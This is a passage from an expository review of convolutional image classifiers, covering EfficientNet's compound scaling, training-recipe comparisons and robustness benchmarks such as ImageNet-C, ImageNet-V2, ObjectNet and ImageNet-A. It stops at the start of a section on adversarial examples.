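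With the chosen constants, each unit increase in φ multiplies the number of operations by 1.2 × 1.21 × 1.3225 = 1.92. At φ = 7, the network has 3.6 times as many layers and 1.9 times as many channels as B0, and its images are 2.66 times as wide, or 596 pixels. The number of operations grows by a factor of 1.92⁷, or about 96. B0 needs 0.39 billion operations, so the rule predicts 37.5 billion for B7, and the reported figure is 37 billion. The number of parameters grows only with the number of layers and the square of the number of channels, so the rule predicts 72 million for B7, which has 66 million.

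### The baseline network

Compound scaling changes the size of a network but not the kind of layers in it, so the result depends on the starting point. Tan and Le found B0 with a search program, as Zoph and colleagues had done for NASNet. The program gave each candidate this score:

accuracy × (FLOPs / 400 million)^−0.07

Doubling the operations multiplies the score by about 0.95. A network with 77% accuracy at the target of 400 million operations therefore gets the same score as one with 80.8% accuracy at 800 million. Tan and Le counted operations instead of measuring speed because they were not targeting a particular device.

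B0 begins with an ordinary 3×3 convolution, followed by 16 blocks of a type called MBConv, short for mobile inverted bottleneck. The design comes from MobileNetV2, a network for phones. A ResNet bottleneck reduces the number of channels before its 3×3 convolution, whereas MBConv usually increases it. One B0 block, for example, receives 112 channels and works in four steps:

1. A 1×1 convolution expands the 112 channels to 672.
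2. A depthwise convolution applies one 5×5 filter to each channel separately. This takes the grouping in ResNeXt to its limit, with one channel per group.
3. A squeeze-and-excitation step, the side network from SENet, reweights the channels.
4. Another 1×1 convolution reduces the 672 channels to 112, and a skip connection adds the block's input.

The three convolutions have 75,264 + 16,800 + 75,264 = 167,328 weights. An ordinary 5×5 convolution on 672 channels would have 11.3 million, more than twice as many as all of B0.

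After the last block, B0 averages each channel over all positions, which leaves 1,280 numbers for a single fully connected layer. This layer has 1.28 million weights, compared with 103 million in VGG's first fully connected layer. Averaging also means the same weights work on images of any size.

### From B0 to B7

The table compares the image sizes the rule gives, assuming φ is the number in the network's name, with those listed in *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021). The other figures come from Tan and Le.

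| Network | Image size by the rule | Image size used | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 | 224 | 5.3 | 0.39 | 77.1% |
| B1 | 258 | 240 | 7.8 | 0.70 | 79.1% |
| B2 | 296 | 260 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 80.1% |
| B3 | 341 | 300 | 12 | 1.8 | 81.6% |
| B4 | 392 | 380 | 19 | 4.2 | 82.9% |
| B5 | 451 | 456 | 30 | 9.9 | 83.6% |
| B6 | 518 | 528 | 43 | 19 | 84.0% |
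| B7 | 596 | 600 | 66 | 37 | 84.3% |

From B5 upwards, the image sizes are within 2% of those the rule gives when φ is the network's number. B2 and B3 use images about 12% smaller than the rule gives, so φ cannot simply be the network's number for the smaller models.

Compound scaling also has diminishing returns. B3 uses 4.6 times as many operations as B0 and is 4.5 points more accurate. B7 uses about 21 times as many operations as B3 and is 2.7 points more accurate.

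The EfficientNets needed much less computation than earlier networks of similar accuracy. B3 was more accurate than ResNeXt-101 with an eighteenth of the operations, and B7 classified an image on one processor core in 3.1 seconds, while GPipe's network took 19 seconds. B4 needed about as many operations as ResNet-50 but was 6.9 percentage points more accurate.

### What the scaling rule contributed

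Tan and Le scaled four networks in different ways, each to roughly four times its original number of operations, to separate the effect of the scaling rule from that of the new architecture. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. MobileNetV1 is an earlier network for phones.

| Network | Unscaled | Depth only | Width only | Resolution only | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 70.6 | not given | 74.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
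| MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 81.1 |

Compound scaling was the most accurate method in every comparison, but its lead over scaling the best single dimension ranged from 2.0 points on B0 to 0.6 on MobileNetV2. On ResNet-50 the lead was 0.7 points, and the compound version used slightly more operations than the version scaled only in depth, 16.7 billion against 16.2 billion. The scaling rule therefore explains only part of EfficientNet's advantage. Tan and Le credit better architectures, better scaling and training settings customised for EfficientNet.

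The exact proportions also mattered little. In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021) tried a rule that needs no search and divides the extra computation equally among depth, width and resolution. To double the operations, each must multiply them by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. This means 1.26 times the depth, 1.12 times the width and 1.12 times the resolution, close to Tan and Le's 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15. Networks scaled from B0 this way closely matched the original EfficientNets in accuracy and speed.

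Dollár and colleagues then shifted the balance towards width in several steps. Accuracy stayed about the same until they increased only the width. It then fell clearly, especially in large networks. Their results support increasing several dimensions together, but not any one set of scaling constants.

### Architecture or training recipe

EfficientNet's training recipe differed from that of the original ResNets in many ways. Training lasted 350 epochs, or passes through the training images, instead of 90. It used AutoAugment, a set of image distortions chosen by a search program, and stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training. The dropout rate increased from 0.2 for B0 to 0.5 for B7, because larger networks overfit more easily.

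Irwan Bello, William Fedus and colleagues, also at Google, measured how much such a training recipe improved an older network. A 200-layer ResNet reached 79.0% top-1 accuracy with its usual training and 82.2% with a recipe close to EfficientNet's, without changing the architecture. Adding squeeze-and-excitation and a few changes to how the network shrinks its images raised accuracy to 83.4%, so about three quarters of the total gain came from training.

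The parts of the recipe depended on each other. When Bello and colleagues made training longer and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by half a point because the network overfitted. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct label slightly below 1, then added 1.3 points. Once the other measures against overfitting were in place, they had to reduce weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and this reduction added 1.5 points.

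Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, did the same for ResNet-50. Their longest recipe ran for 600 epochs and raised the model's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4% on images of the same size. The recipe combined several augmentations, including Mixup, which blends two photographs, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. Since a blended picture shows two objects, the loss treated both labels as correct.

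Both Wightman and colleagues and Dollár and colleagues also retrained EfficientNets with their own recipes. ResNet-50 and B4 need about the same number of operations, so they make a useful comparison:

| Training | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in Tan and Le | 76.0% | 82.9% | 6.9 |
| Dollár and colleagues, 400 epochs | 79.5% | 82.7% | 3.2 |
| Wightman and colleagues, 300 epochs | 79.8% | 82.4% | 2.6 |
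| Wightman and colleagues, 600 epochs | 80.4% | 81.6% | 1.2 |

More than half of EfficientNet-B4's original lead over ResNet-50 disappears when both networks have the same modern training. The remaining lead combines the effects of architecture and image size, because B4 takes 380-pixel images and ResNet-50 takes 224-pixel ones.

The last row probably understates B4, since Wightman and colleagues tuned their recipe for ResNet-50 and did not adjust it for the other networks. B4 did worse with 600 epochs than with 300, which suggests that it needed stronger measures against overfitting. Wightman and colleagues warn that even a shared recipe can favour one architecture. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many parameters. ResNet-50 led by 79.9% to 79.6% with a recipe tuned for it, but DeiT-S led by 80.4% to 79.2% when the recipe was tuned for DeiT-S.

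How much a training recipe helps also depends on the network's size. The 600-epoch recipe added 1.7 points to ResNet-18, 4.3 to ResNet-50 and 3.7 to ResNet-152. Comparing small and large networks trained with an old recipe can therefore understate how much size helps.

Accuracy also varies by chance. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the 300-epoch recipe 100 times, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the images. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between single runs of two networks is weak evidence that one is better.

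### Fewer operations but slower training

EfficientNet's low operation counts did not make it fast on the processors used for training. Bello and colleagues compared B6 with ResNet-RS-350, a 350-layer network from the family they built with their improved recipe. Both had an accuracy of 84.0%. The ResNet had 3.8 times as many parameters and needed 1.8 times as many operations, but it trained 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips and used less than half the memory. (Bello and colleagues count a multiplication and its addition separately, so their operation counts for EfficientNets are about twice those in the table above.)

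Depthwise convolutions are one cause. A 3×3 depthwise filter performs nine multiplications for each number it outputs, while an ordinary 3×3 filter on 64 channels performs 576. The processor therefore spends much of its time moving data to and from memory instead of multiplying. MBConv blocks make this worse by expanding the number of channels before the depthwise convolution, and large images add more data.

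Dollár and colleagues found that training time depends closely on the number of activations, which are the values that the convolutional layers output. Across scaled versions of B0, the correlation with training time was 0.99 for activations, 0.81 for operations and 0.56 for parameters. Increasing the operations 16-fold multiplies the activations by 16 if only depth or only resolution grows, by about 10 under the equal-shares rule, and by 4 if only width grows.

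They therefore proposed putting most of the extra computation into width and a little into depth and resolution. When B0 was scaled this way to about as many operations as B4, it reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for B4 under the same training recipe. One epoch took 11 minutes, compared with 19 for B4, although the wider network had nearly twice as many parameters.

Bello and colleagues disagreed with Dollár and colleagues about width. They trained ResNets of many sizes and found that extra width worked best in runs of 10 epochs, but extra depth worked much better in runs of 350, where wide networks overfitted. They concluded that a scaling rule found on small networks or in short runs may fail on larger networks or in longer runs, and criticised Tan and Le for deriving their rule from the small B0 network. The two 2021 papers give conflicting advice partly because Dollár and colleagues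 were looking for the best combination of speed and accuracy, though their rule still adds some depth.

The two groups agreed that image resolution should increase more slowly than in EfficientNet. Bello and colleagues saw diminishing returns above 320 pixels. When they reduced the image sizes of EfficientNets without changing width or depth, the trade-off between speed and accuracy improved.

### The mismatch between training and test images

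Larger test images can also raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to fine detail. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) noticed that standard preprocessing makes objects look larger in training than in testing. In training, the program crops a random region, which may cover as little as 8% of the photograph, and resizes it to 224×224 pixels. In testing, it crops a large square from the centre. On average, objects are about 80% as wide in test images as in training images.

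A convolutional filter does not automatically recognise a pattern at a different size, so the network has to learn each size from examples. Touvron and colleagues call the mismatch a distribution shift, and it had been part of the standard procedure for years. They trained a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel images and tested it at several sizes:

| Test image size (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
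|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

The network was trained on 224-pixel images but was most accurate at 288 pixels. At that resolution, objects appear about the same size as in training (224/0.80 = 280). Accuracy fell at higher resolutions.

Image size also affects the averages that go into the final layer. At 224 pixels, the network averages each channel over a 7×7 grid, and only 0.5% of the averages are zero. At 64 pixels the grid is 2×2, and 29.8% are zero, so the final layer receives numbers unlike those it was trained on.

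The remedy, known as FixRes, is to train the last layers a little longer at the test size. This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 79.0% on 384-pixel images. A ResNet-50 trained on 128-pixel images and then adjusted for 224-pixel images reached 77.1%, about the same as one trained at 224 throughout. Some of the benefit of high resolution can therefore come from matching the size of objects in training and testing, even when the network stays almost the same.

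### EfficientNetV2

In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) revised their own design to make training faster. They first confirmed that training on smaller images saved time without reducing accuracy. B6 reached 84.6% with 380-pixel images and 84.3% with 512-pixel images, and it trained up to 2.2 times as fast with the smaller ones.

EfficientNetV2 also replaced some MBConv blocks with Fused-MBConv, which combines the 1×1 expansion and the depthwise convolution into one ordinary 3×3 convolution. In EfficientNet-B4, using Fused-MBConv only in the early stages raised the operations from 4.5 to 7.5 billion but increased training speed on a TPU by 38%. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.1%. Using it in every block increased the parameters from 19 to 132 million, lowered accuracy to 81.7% and made training on a TPU slower than with the original B4.

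Tan and Le ran a new search to choose where to use each kind of block, with a score that penalised training time and parameter count instead of the number of operations. They also changed the scaling rule, capping images at 480 pixels and adding more layers to the later stages than to the early ones, whereas the original rule had scaled every stage equally.

Image size and augmentation strength increased together during training because the best strength depended on image size. In a test on one network, stronger augmentation lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 77.7% on 128-pixel images but raised it from 82.5% to 83.2% on 300-pixel images.

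The best EfficientNetV2 trained only on ImageNet reached 85.7% accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet21k, a version of ImageNet about ten times as large, raised this to 87.3%.

### Evidence on shifted images

The original EfficientNet paper contains no test under distribution shift. Tan and Le evaluated the networks on ImageNet, where B7 scored 84.26% on the validation images and 84.33% on the test images. They also used eight other datasets, but they retrained the networks on each one first.

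"EfficientNet: Rethinking Model Scaling for Convolutional Neural Networks" includes heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to a network's answer. On a few random validation images, the compound-scaled version of B0 relied more on the relevant objects and their details than versions scaled in one dimension. This might make a network less dependent on backgrounds, but a handful of ordinary ImageNet pictures is too little evidence to tell.

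Wightman and colleagues did test their retrained networks on ImageNet-V2, the name for the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. With the 600-epoch recipe, the results were:

| Network | FLOPs (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 71.5% | 59.4% | 12.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 80.4% | 68.7% | 11.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 11.6 | 82.0% | 70.6% | 11.4 |
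| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 | 77.0% | 65.0% | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 1.0 | 80.4% | 69.3% | 11.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2 | 81.6% | 70.8% | 10.8 |

Larger networks in both families were more accurate on the new photographs and lost slightly less accuracy compared with the original images. But ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2, which are equally accurate on the original images, differ by only 0.6 points on the new ones, although ResNet-50 uses four times as many operations. That difference is smaller than the 1.3-point range in ImageNet-V2 accuracy that chance alone produced across the 100 repeated runs of ResNet-50.

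Adjusting for image size also helped on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet* (2020), a follow-up by Touvron and colleagues, compares EfficientNets with and without the FixRes adjustment, all trained with extra images by a method called Noisy Student. The adjustment raised B0's score on ImageNet-V2 from 67.7% to 69.4% and B3's from 73.9% to 75.0%.

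## The first tests on corrupted and newly collected images, 2018 and 2019

In 2018 and 2019, several research groups built test sets for classifiers already trained on ImageNet. Some altered the existing validation images, and others collected new photographs. They ran old and new networks on the same images, so their results show how much of the progress since AlexNet carried over to different kinds of images.

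### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Earlier studies of noisy or blurred images had each used their own selection of distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed a standard set called ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
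- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

A program applies each type of corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five severities, producing 75 altered copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions. Earlier work had found that training a network on one type of blur does not necessarily make it accurate on another, so a good score after such training would be little evidence of accuracy on unexpected damage.

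Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, is 92.3% for impulse noise and 56.5% for brightness. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the top-1 error at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean of the 15 values is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

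The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images from every term, so it compares how much the errors rise. The two measures can diverge widely. On JPEG-compressed images, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet, but its error rises more. AlexNet's error rises by 17.2 points, from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 60.7% on compressed ones. ResNet-50's rises by 22.8 points, from 23.9% to an average of about 46.7%. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 77, while its relative corruption error is about 132.

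The same thing happens, less dramatically, in the averages over all corruptions:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
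| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

When the scores are converted back into accuracy, AlexNet falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 39%. ResNet-50's lead shrinks from 19.6 points to about 18. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that higher accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

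That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points. AlexNet's clean accuracy is only 56.5%, which limits how many points it can lose and so how badly it can do on the relative measure. AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps about 51%, so ResNet-50 is clearly more robust when the comparison uses the share of accuracy kept.

Errors also vary widely between corruptions, which the average does not show. ResNet-50's relative error is far below AlexNet's 100 for brightness (62) and fog (79), but above it for frosted glass (126) and elastic stretching (146). Batch normalisation lowered VGG-19's corruption error in fog from 75 to 69, even though it uses fixed constants from the training images.

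### Larger networks on ImageNet-C

The DenseNets and ResNeXts at the bottom of the table lost fewer points than AlexNet, and their larger versions lost fewer than the smaller ones. Better accuracy on clean images cannot explain why DenseNet-121's relative mCE is 12 points lower than ResNet-50's, because DenseNet-121 has the higher clean error.

Larger networks were more robust in only some families. Going from 11 to 19 layers left VGG's relative mCE almost unchanged, and ResNet-50 did slightly worse than ResNet-18. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute the gains in the other two families, DenseNet and ResNeXt, to greater capacity, redundancy and the combining of many features, which they call feature aggregation. They expected networks with more depth, width and aggregation to be more robust still. Removing more weights from CondenseNet, a small relative of DenseNet, raised its clean error from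 26.3% to 28.9% and its mCE from 80.8 to 84.6.

Networks that process an image at several scales at once also did better than ResNet-50. One of them, Multigrid, had an mCE of 73.3 with a clean error of 24.6%, and it was particularly good on noise. Denoising the images first worsened ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Averaging predictions over ten patches, the method behind many early ImageNet scores, made ResNet-50 more accurate but improved its mCE by no more than would be expected from the gain in accuracy.

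### Changing answers between near-identical frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second set, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a network's prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. Each validation image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. There are ten kinds of perturbation, including one that shifts the image sideways by one pixel per frame and others that rotate it, brighten it or change its size a little.

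The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the network's top answer differs. For noise, where the frames do not form a sequence, each frame is compared with the clean image. When the picture gradually changed size, ResNet-18's top answer differed in 15.6% of pairs, or nearly five times in 30 steps, although a person would see the same object throughout.

The mean flip rate is a network's flip probability as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the perturbations. It was 66.9 for VGG-19, 58.0 for ResNet-50, 46.9 for DenseNet-161 and 43.2 for ResNeXt-101. Later and larger networks were much steadier than AlexNet, though still far from stable.

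Models with steadier predictions were not always more robust to corruption. When images were shifted one pixel at a time, VGG-19 changed its answer slightly less often than ResNet-50, despite its worse mCE. The flip rate also doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model that gave every image the same label would have a perfect score. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to define a relative version of the flip rate, which makes it unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater accuracy.

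### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of validation images that researchers had been using for years. ImageNet-V2, the test set by Recht and colleagues described earlier, instead contains unaltered photographs that no network or designer had seen.

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for candidate images using the documented queries for each category. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed the category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained some original validation images, so that their selection frequencies could be measured too. For each category, the researchers chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched the distribution among the originals, and removed mislabelled ones by hand. This produced 10,000 images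 with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images.

All the networks did worse on the new set. The last column below shows each network's error on the new set divided by its error on the original set. PNASNet is a 2018 network designed, like NASNet, by a search program.

| Network | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Errors multiplied by |
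|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.29 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 1.48 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.52 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.63 |

The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one:

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

The line gives 66.7% for ResNet-152, close to the measured 67.0%, and 42.5% for AlexNet, which is 1.5 points too low. Its slope is 1.11, so a network that scores one point higher on the original images tends to score 1.11 points higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues describe this as robustness improving with accuracy.

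The trend reverses when measured by the relative increase in errors. AlexNet makes 29% more errors on the new images than on the old ones, while PNASNet makes 63% more. PNASNet is still right far more often than AlexNet, but its original error rate underestimates its new one by a larger proportion.

Recht and colleagues also tried a scale on which neither effect is built in. The probit scale replaces an accuracy by the point on a standard normal curve that has this share of the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This gave a better fit than the straight line. They offer a simple model to show how such a pattern could arise. Every image has a difficulty, every network has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer increases with skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy is

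Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the share of the standard normal curve to the left of a point. A test set with harder images but the same spread of difficulty then lowers every network by the same amount on the probit scale. AlexNet actually falls from 0.16 to −0.15 and PNASNet from 0.95 to 0.59, which are drops of 0.31 and 0.36. On this scale the better network has no advantage in robustness. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is only an illustration.

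### Had the networks overfitted the test set?

For years, researchers had been choosing network designs and training settings by their scores on the same 50,000 validation images. A design might therefore have been chosen because it happened to suit those images, and its score would overstate its accuracy on others. Recht and colleagues built the new set largely to check for this.

Chance alone could not explain the drop, since the networks lost 11 to 14 points and the sampling error is only about one. The later networks' advantage over older ones grew on the new images, with a slope of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19). Overfitting should have shrunk that advantage, because the later networks followed a longer series of choices made on the original images.

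Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same number of points. It also does not rule out overfitting to the way ImageNet was labelled, because the new set was labelled the same way. *Are we done with ImageNet?* tested this by collecting new labels for the original validation images with a more careful method. Recent networks had gained substantially less accuracy on the new labels than on the original ones.

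Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how people had selected the images, and two other versions of their test set showed how much selection matters. All three used correctly labelled pictures from the same pool:

| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 |
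| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and the networks designed to match it.

### A statistical bias in the matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matched images could be harder than intended because a selection frequency based on ten workers per picture is only a noisy estimate. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. After ten flips of every coin, about one fair coin in a thousand has landed heads each time. That coin matches the rigged ones so far, but it will almost certainly land tails at least once in the next ten flips.

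The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr candidates had not. A candidate that seven out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an original image with the same score. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered one. For the example distributions they plot, the unfiltered share is 4/(n + 4) with n workers per picture, or 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

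Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets to new workers, with 40 judgements per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher frequency for the replacements. The new workers had to pass a screening and received higher pay, which may explain why both figures are higher than before. Engstrom and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five judgements per picture instead of ten, the networks' average drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected with more noise.

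Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on 40 judgements are still noisy, and correcting for this noise with a statistical model reduced the drop further, to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. On this estimate, about 70% of the drop came from the matching procedure. The remainder could include a real distribution shift, overfitting, or differences between workers that the statistical model omits.

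The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of 1 means that strong and weak networks lose about the same number of points, so robustness no longer appears to grow much with accuracy. The evidence against progressive overfitting is weaker too, though there is still no sign that later networks gained less on new images.

### People on the old and new images

If the replacement images were simply less clear, people should also do worse on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, with five of them labelling the images. At least three of the five had also worked on ImageNet-V2.

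To correct the scoring, three labellers first reviewed every distinct answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 images and marked each as right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the validation images had more than one correct label. An elephant with tusks, for example, fits both "African elephant" and "tusker". Multi-label accuracy, which accepts any correct label, was typically about 9 points higher than top-1 accuracy.

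All five labellers practised on 3,000 other validation images, with a guide to the categories that eventually ran to 400 pages. They then labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new images in random order over 28 days. The table gives multi-label accuracy for the people and three of the networks:

| Labeller or network | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
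| EfficientNet-B8 | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Human accuracy changed by less than one point, which is within sampling error. Participants A, B and C had seen the test images during the review, though they took a six-month break before training. D and E had never seen them and did just as well, so memory is an unlikely explanation.

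These results are compatible with the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found, because a picture that hurried crowd workers tend to skip may still be easy for someone with a labelling guide and no time limit. But the results show that the new images contain enough information to be classified correctly, and that the networks misclassified them more often than the old ones. The two strongest networks lost less accuracy than ResNet-50, but EfficientNet-B8's errors rose by a larger proportion, about 80% compared with about 50% for ResNet-50.

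The human labellers' results also cast doubt on the 2015 claims of human-level accuracy, since all five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015. They made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best labeller was right more than 99% of the time on both sets, while the best network reached 95% on the original images and 89% on the new ones. Networks later improved on the original set. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports multi-label accuracy above 97%, and its review found that nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" were acceptable answers.

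### Household objects in unusual positions

ImageNet-V2 matches ImageNet as closely as possible, including in how objects are usually photographed. People who post photographs online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned the photographs for *ObjectNet* to remove these regularities.

Barbu and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph common objects at home with a phone. An app assigned one of four rooms at random, along with one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. It displayed a box on the screen to show the required position, and the worker lined up the object with it. The workers saw no example pictures because these might have influenced their choice of object. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 types of object. They discarded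 many of the rest because workers without the right object had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and Barbu and colleagues tested six networks on those categories, from AlexNet to PNASNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap remained after six years of progress. The licence forbids training on the images, to prevent networks from learning patterns specific to ObjectNet.

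Ali Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, questions how much of this gap comes from unusual positions. He argues that many ObjectNet pictures contain several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures often show just one, so a network may correctly name an object other than the intended one. He drew a box around the intended object in 18,574 photographs and ran six networks on the cropped boxes.

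Cropping raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the published results. In Borji's own program, the networks scored lower on the full photographs than in the original study, and cropping improved those scores by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 27% to 70%. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), an earlier version of the critique, estimated that even a gain of 30 points over the published results would leave a gap of at least 15 points. Borji's main objection was clutter, but he also noticed some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise.

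Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and many backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, and Borji had not counted the objects in the two sets when he first made his case. Cropping removes distractions, but it also makes the object larger, which matters for networks that are sensitive to size, and it relies on a person who already knows what to look for. Some of the recovered accuracy therefore comes from help that a classifier would not get in use. The published gap is larger than the effect of unusual positions alone, but in both researchers' results a large loss remains after the easy explanations are taken into account.

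### Images selected for ResNet-50's mistakes

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Researchers downloaded photographs of ImageNet categories from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations. They then removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct category more than 15% confidence.

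The images were selected so that ResNet-50 would score close to zero. Weaker networks also score very low, because they share many of its mistakes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other networks also reliably misclassify the images that fool ResNet-50. As ImageNet accuracy increases, scores on ImageNet-A therefore stay nearly flat up to about ResNet-50's level, and then rise sharply. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found that above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

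A hypothetical example shows why the curve is so steep. Suppose ResNet-50 labels 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the filtered test consists of the other 240. A slightly better network gets 20 of those 240 right but mislabels 10 that ResNet-50 got right. Accuracy on all 1,000 photographs is then 77%, up from ResNet-50's 76%. On the filtered test it rises from 0% to 8.3%, because the test counts the 20 new successes without the 10 new failures.

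The photographs in ImageNet-A and the mistakes networks make on them are real, but the test favours any network whose mistakes differ from ResNet-50's. A large gain on it is therefore poor evidence of a gain in robustness.

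## Adversarial examples, augmentation and self-training, 2013 to today

Researchers had to search for the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, but an attacker can make a network misclassify almost any image by slightly changing its pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Researchers then tried to train networks to withstand such changes, and some of their methods also improved accuracy on corrupted and difficult images.

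### The smallest change that fools a network

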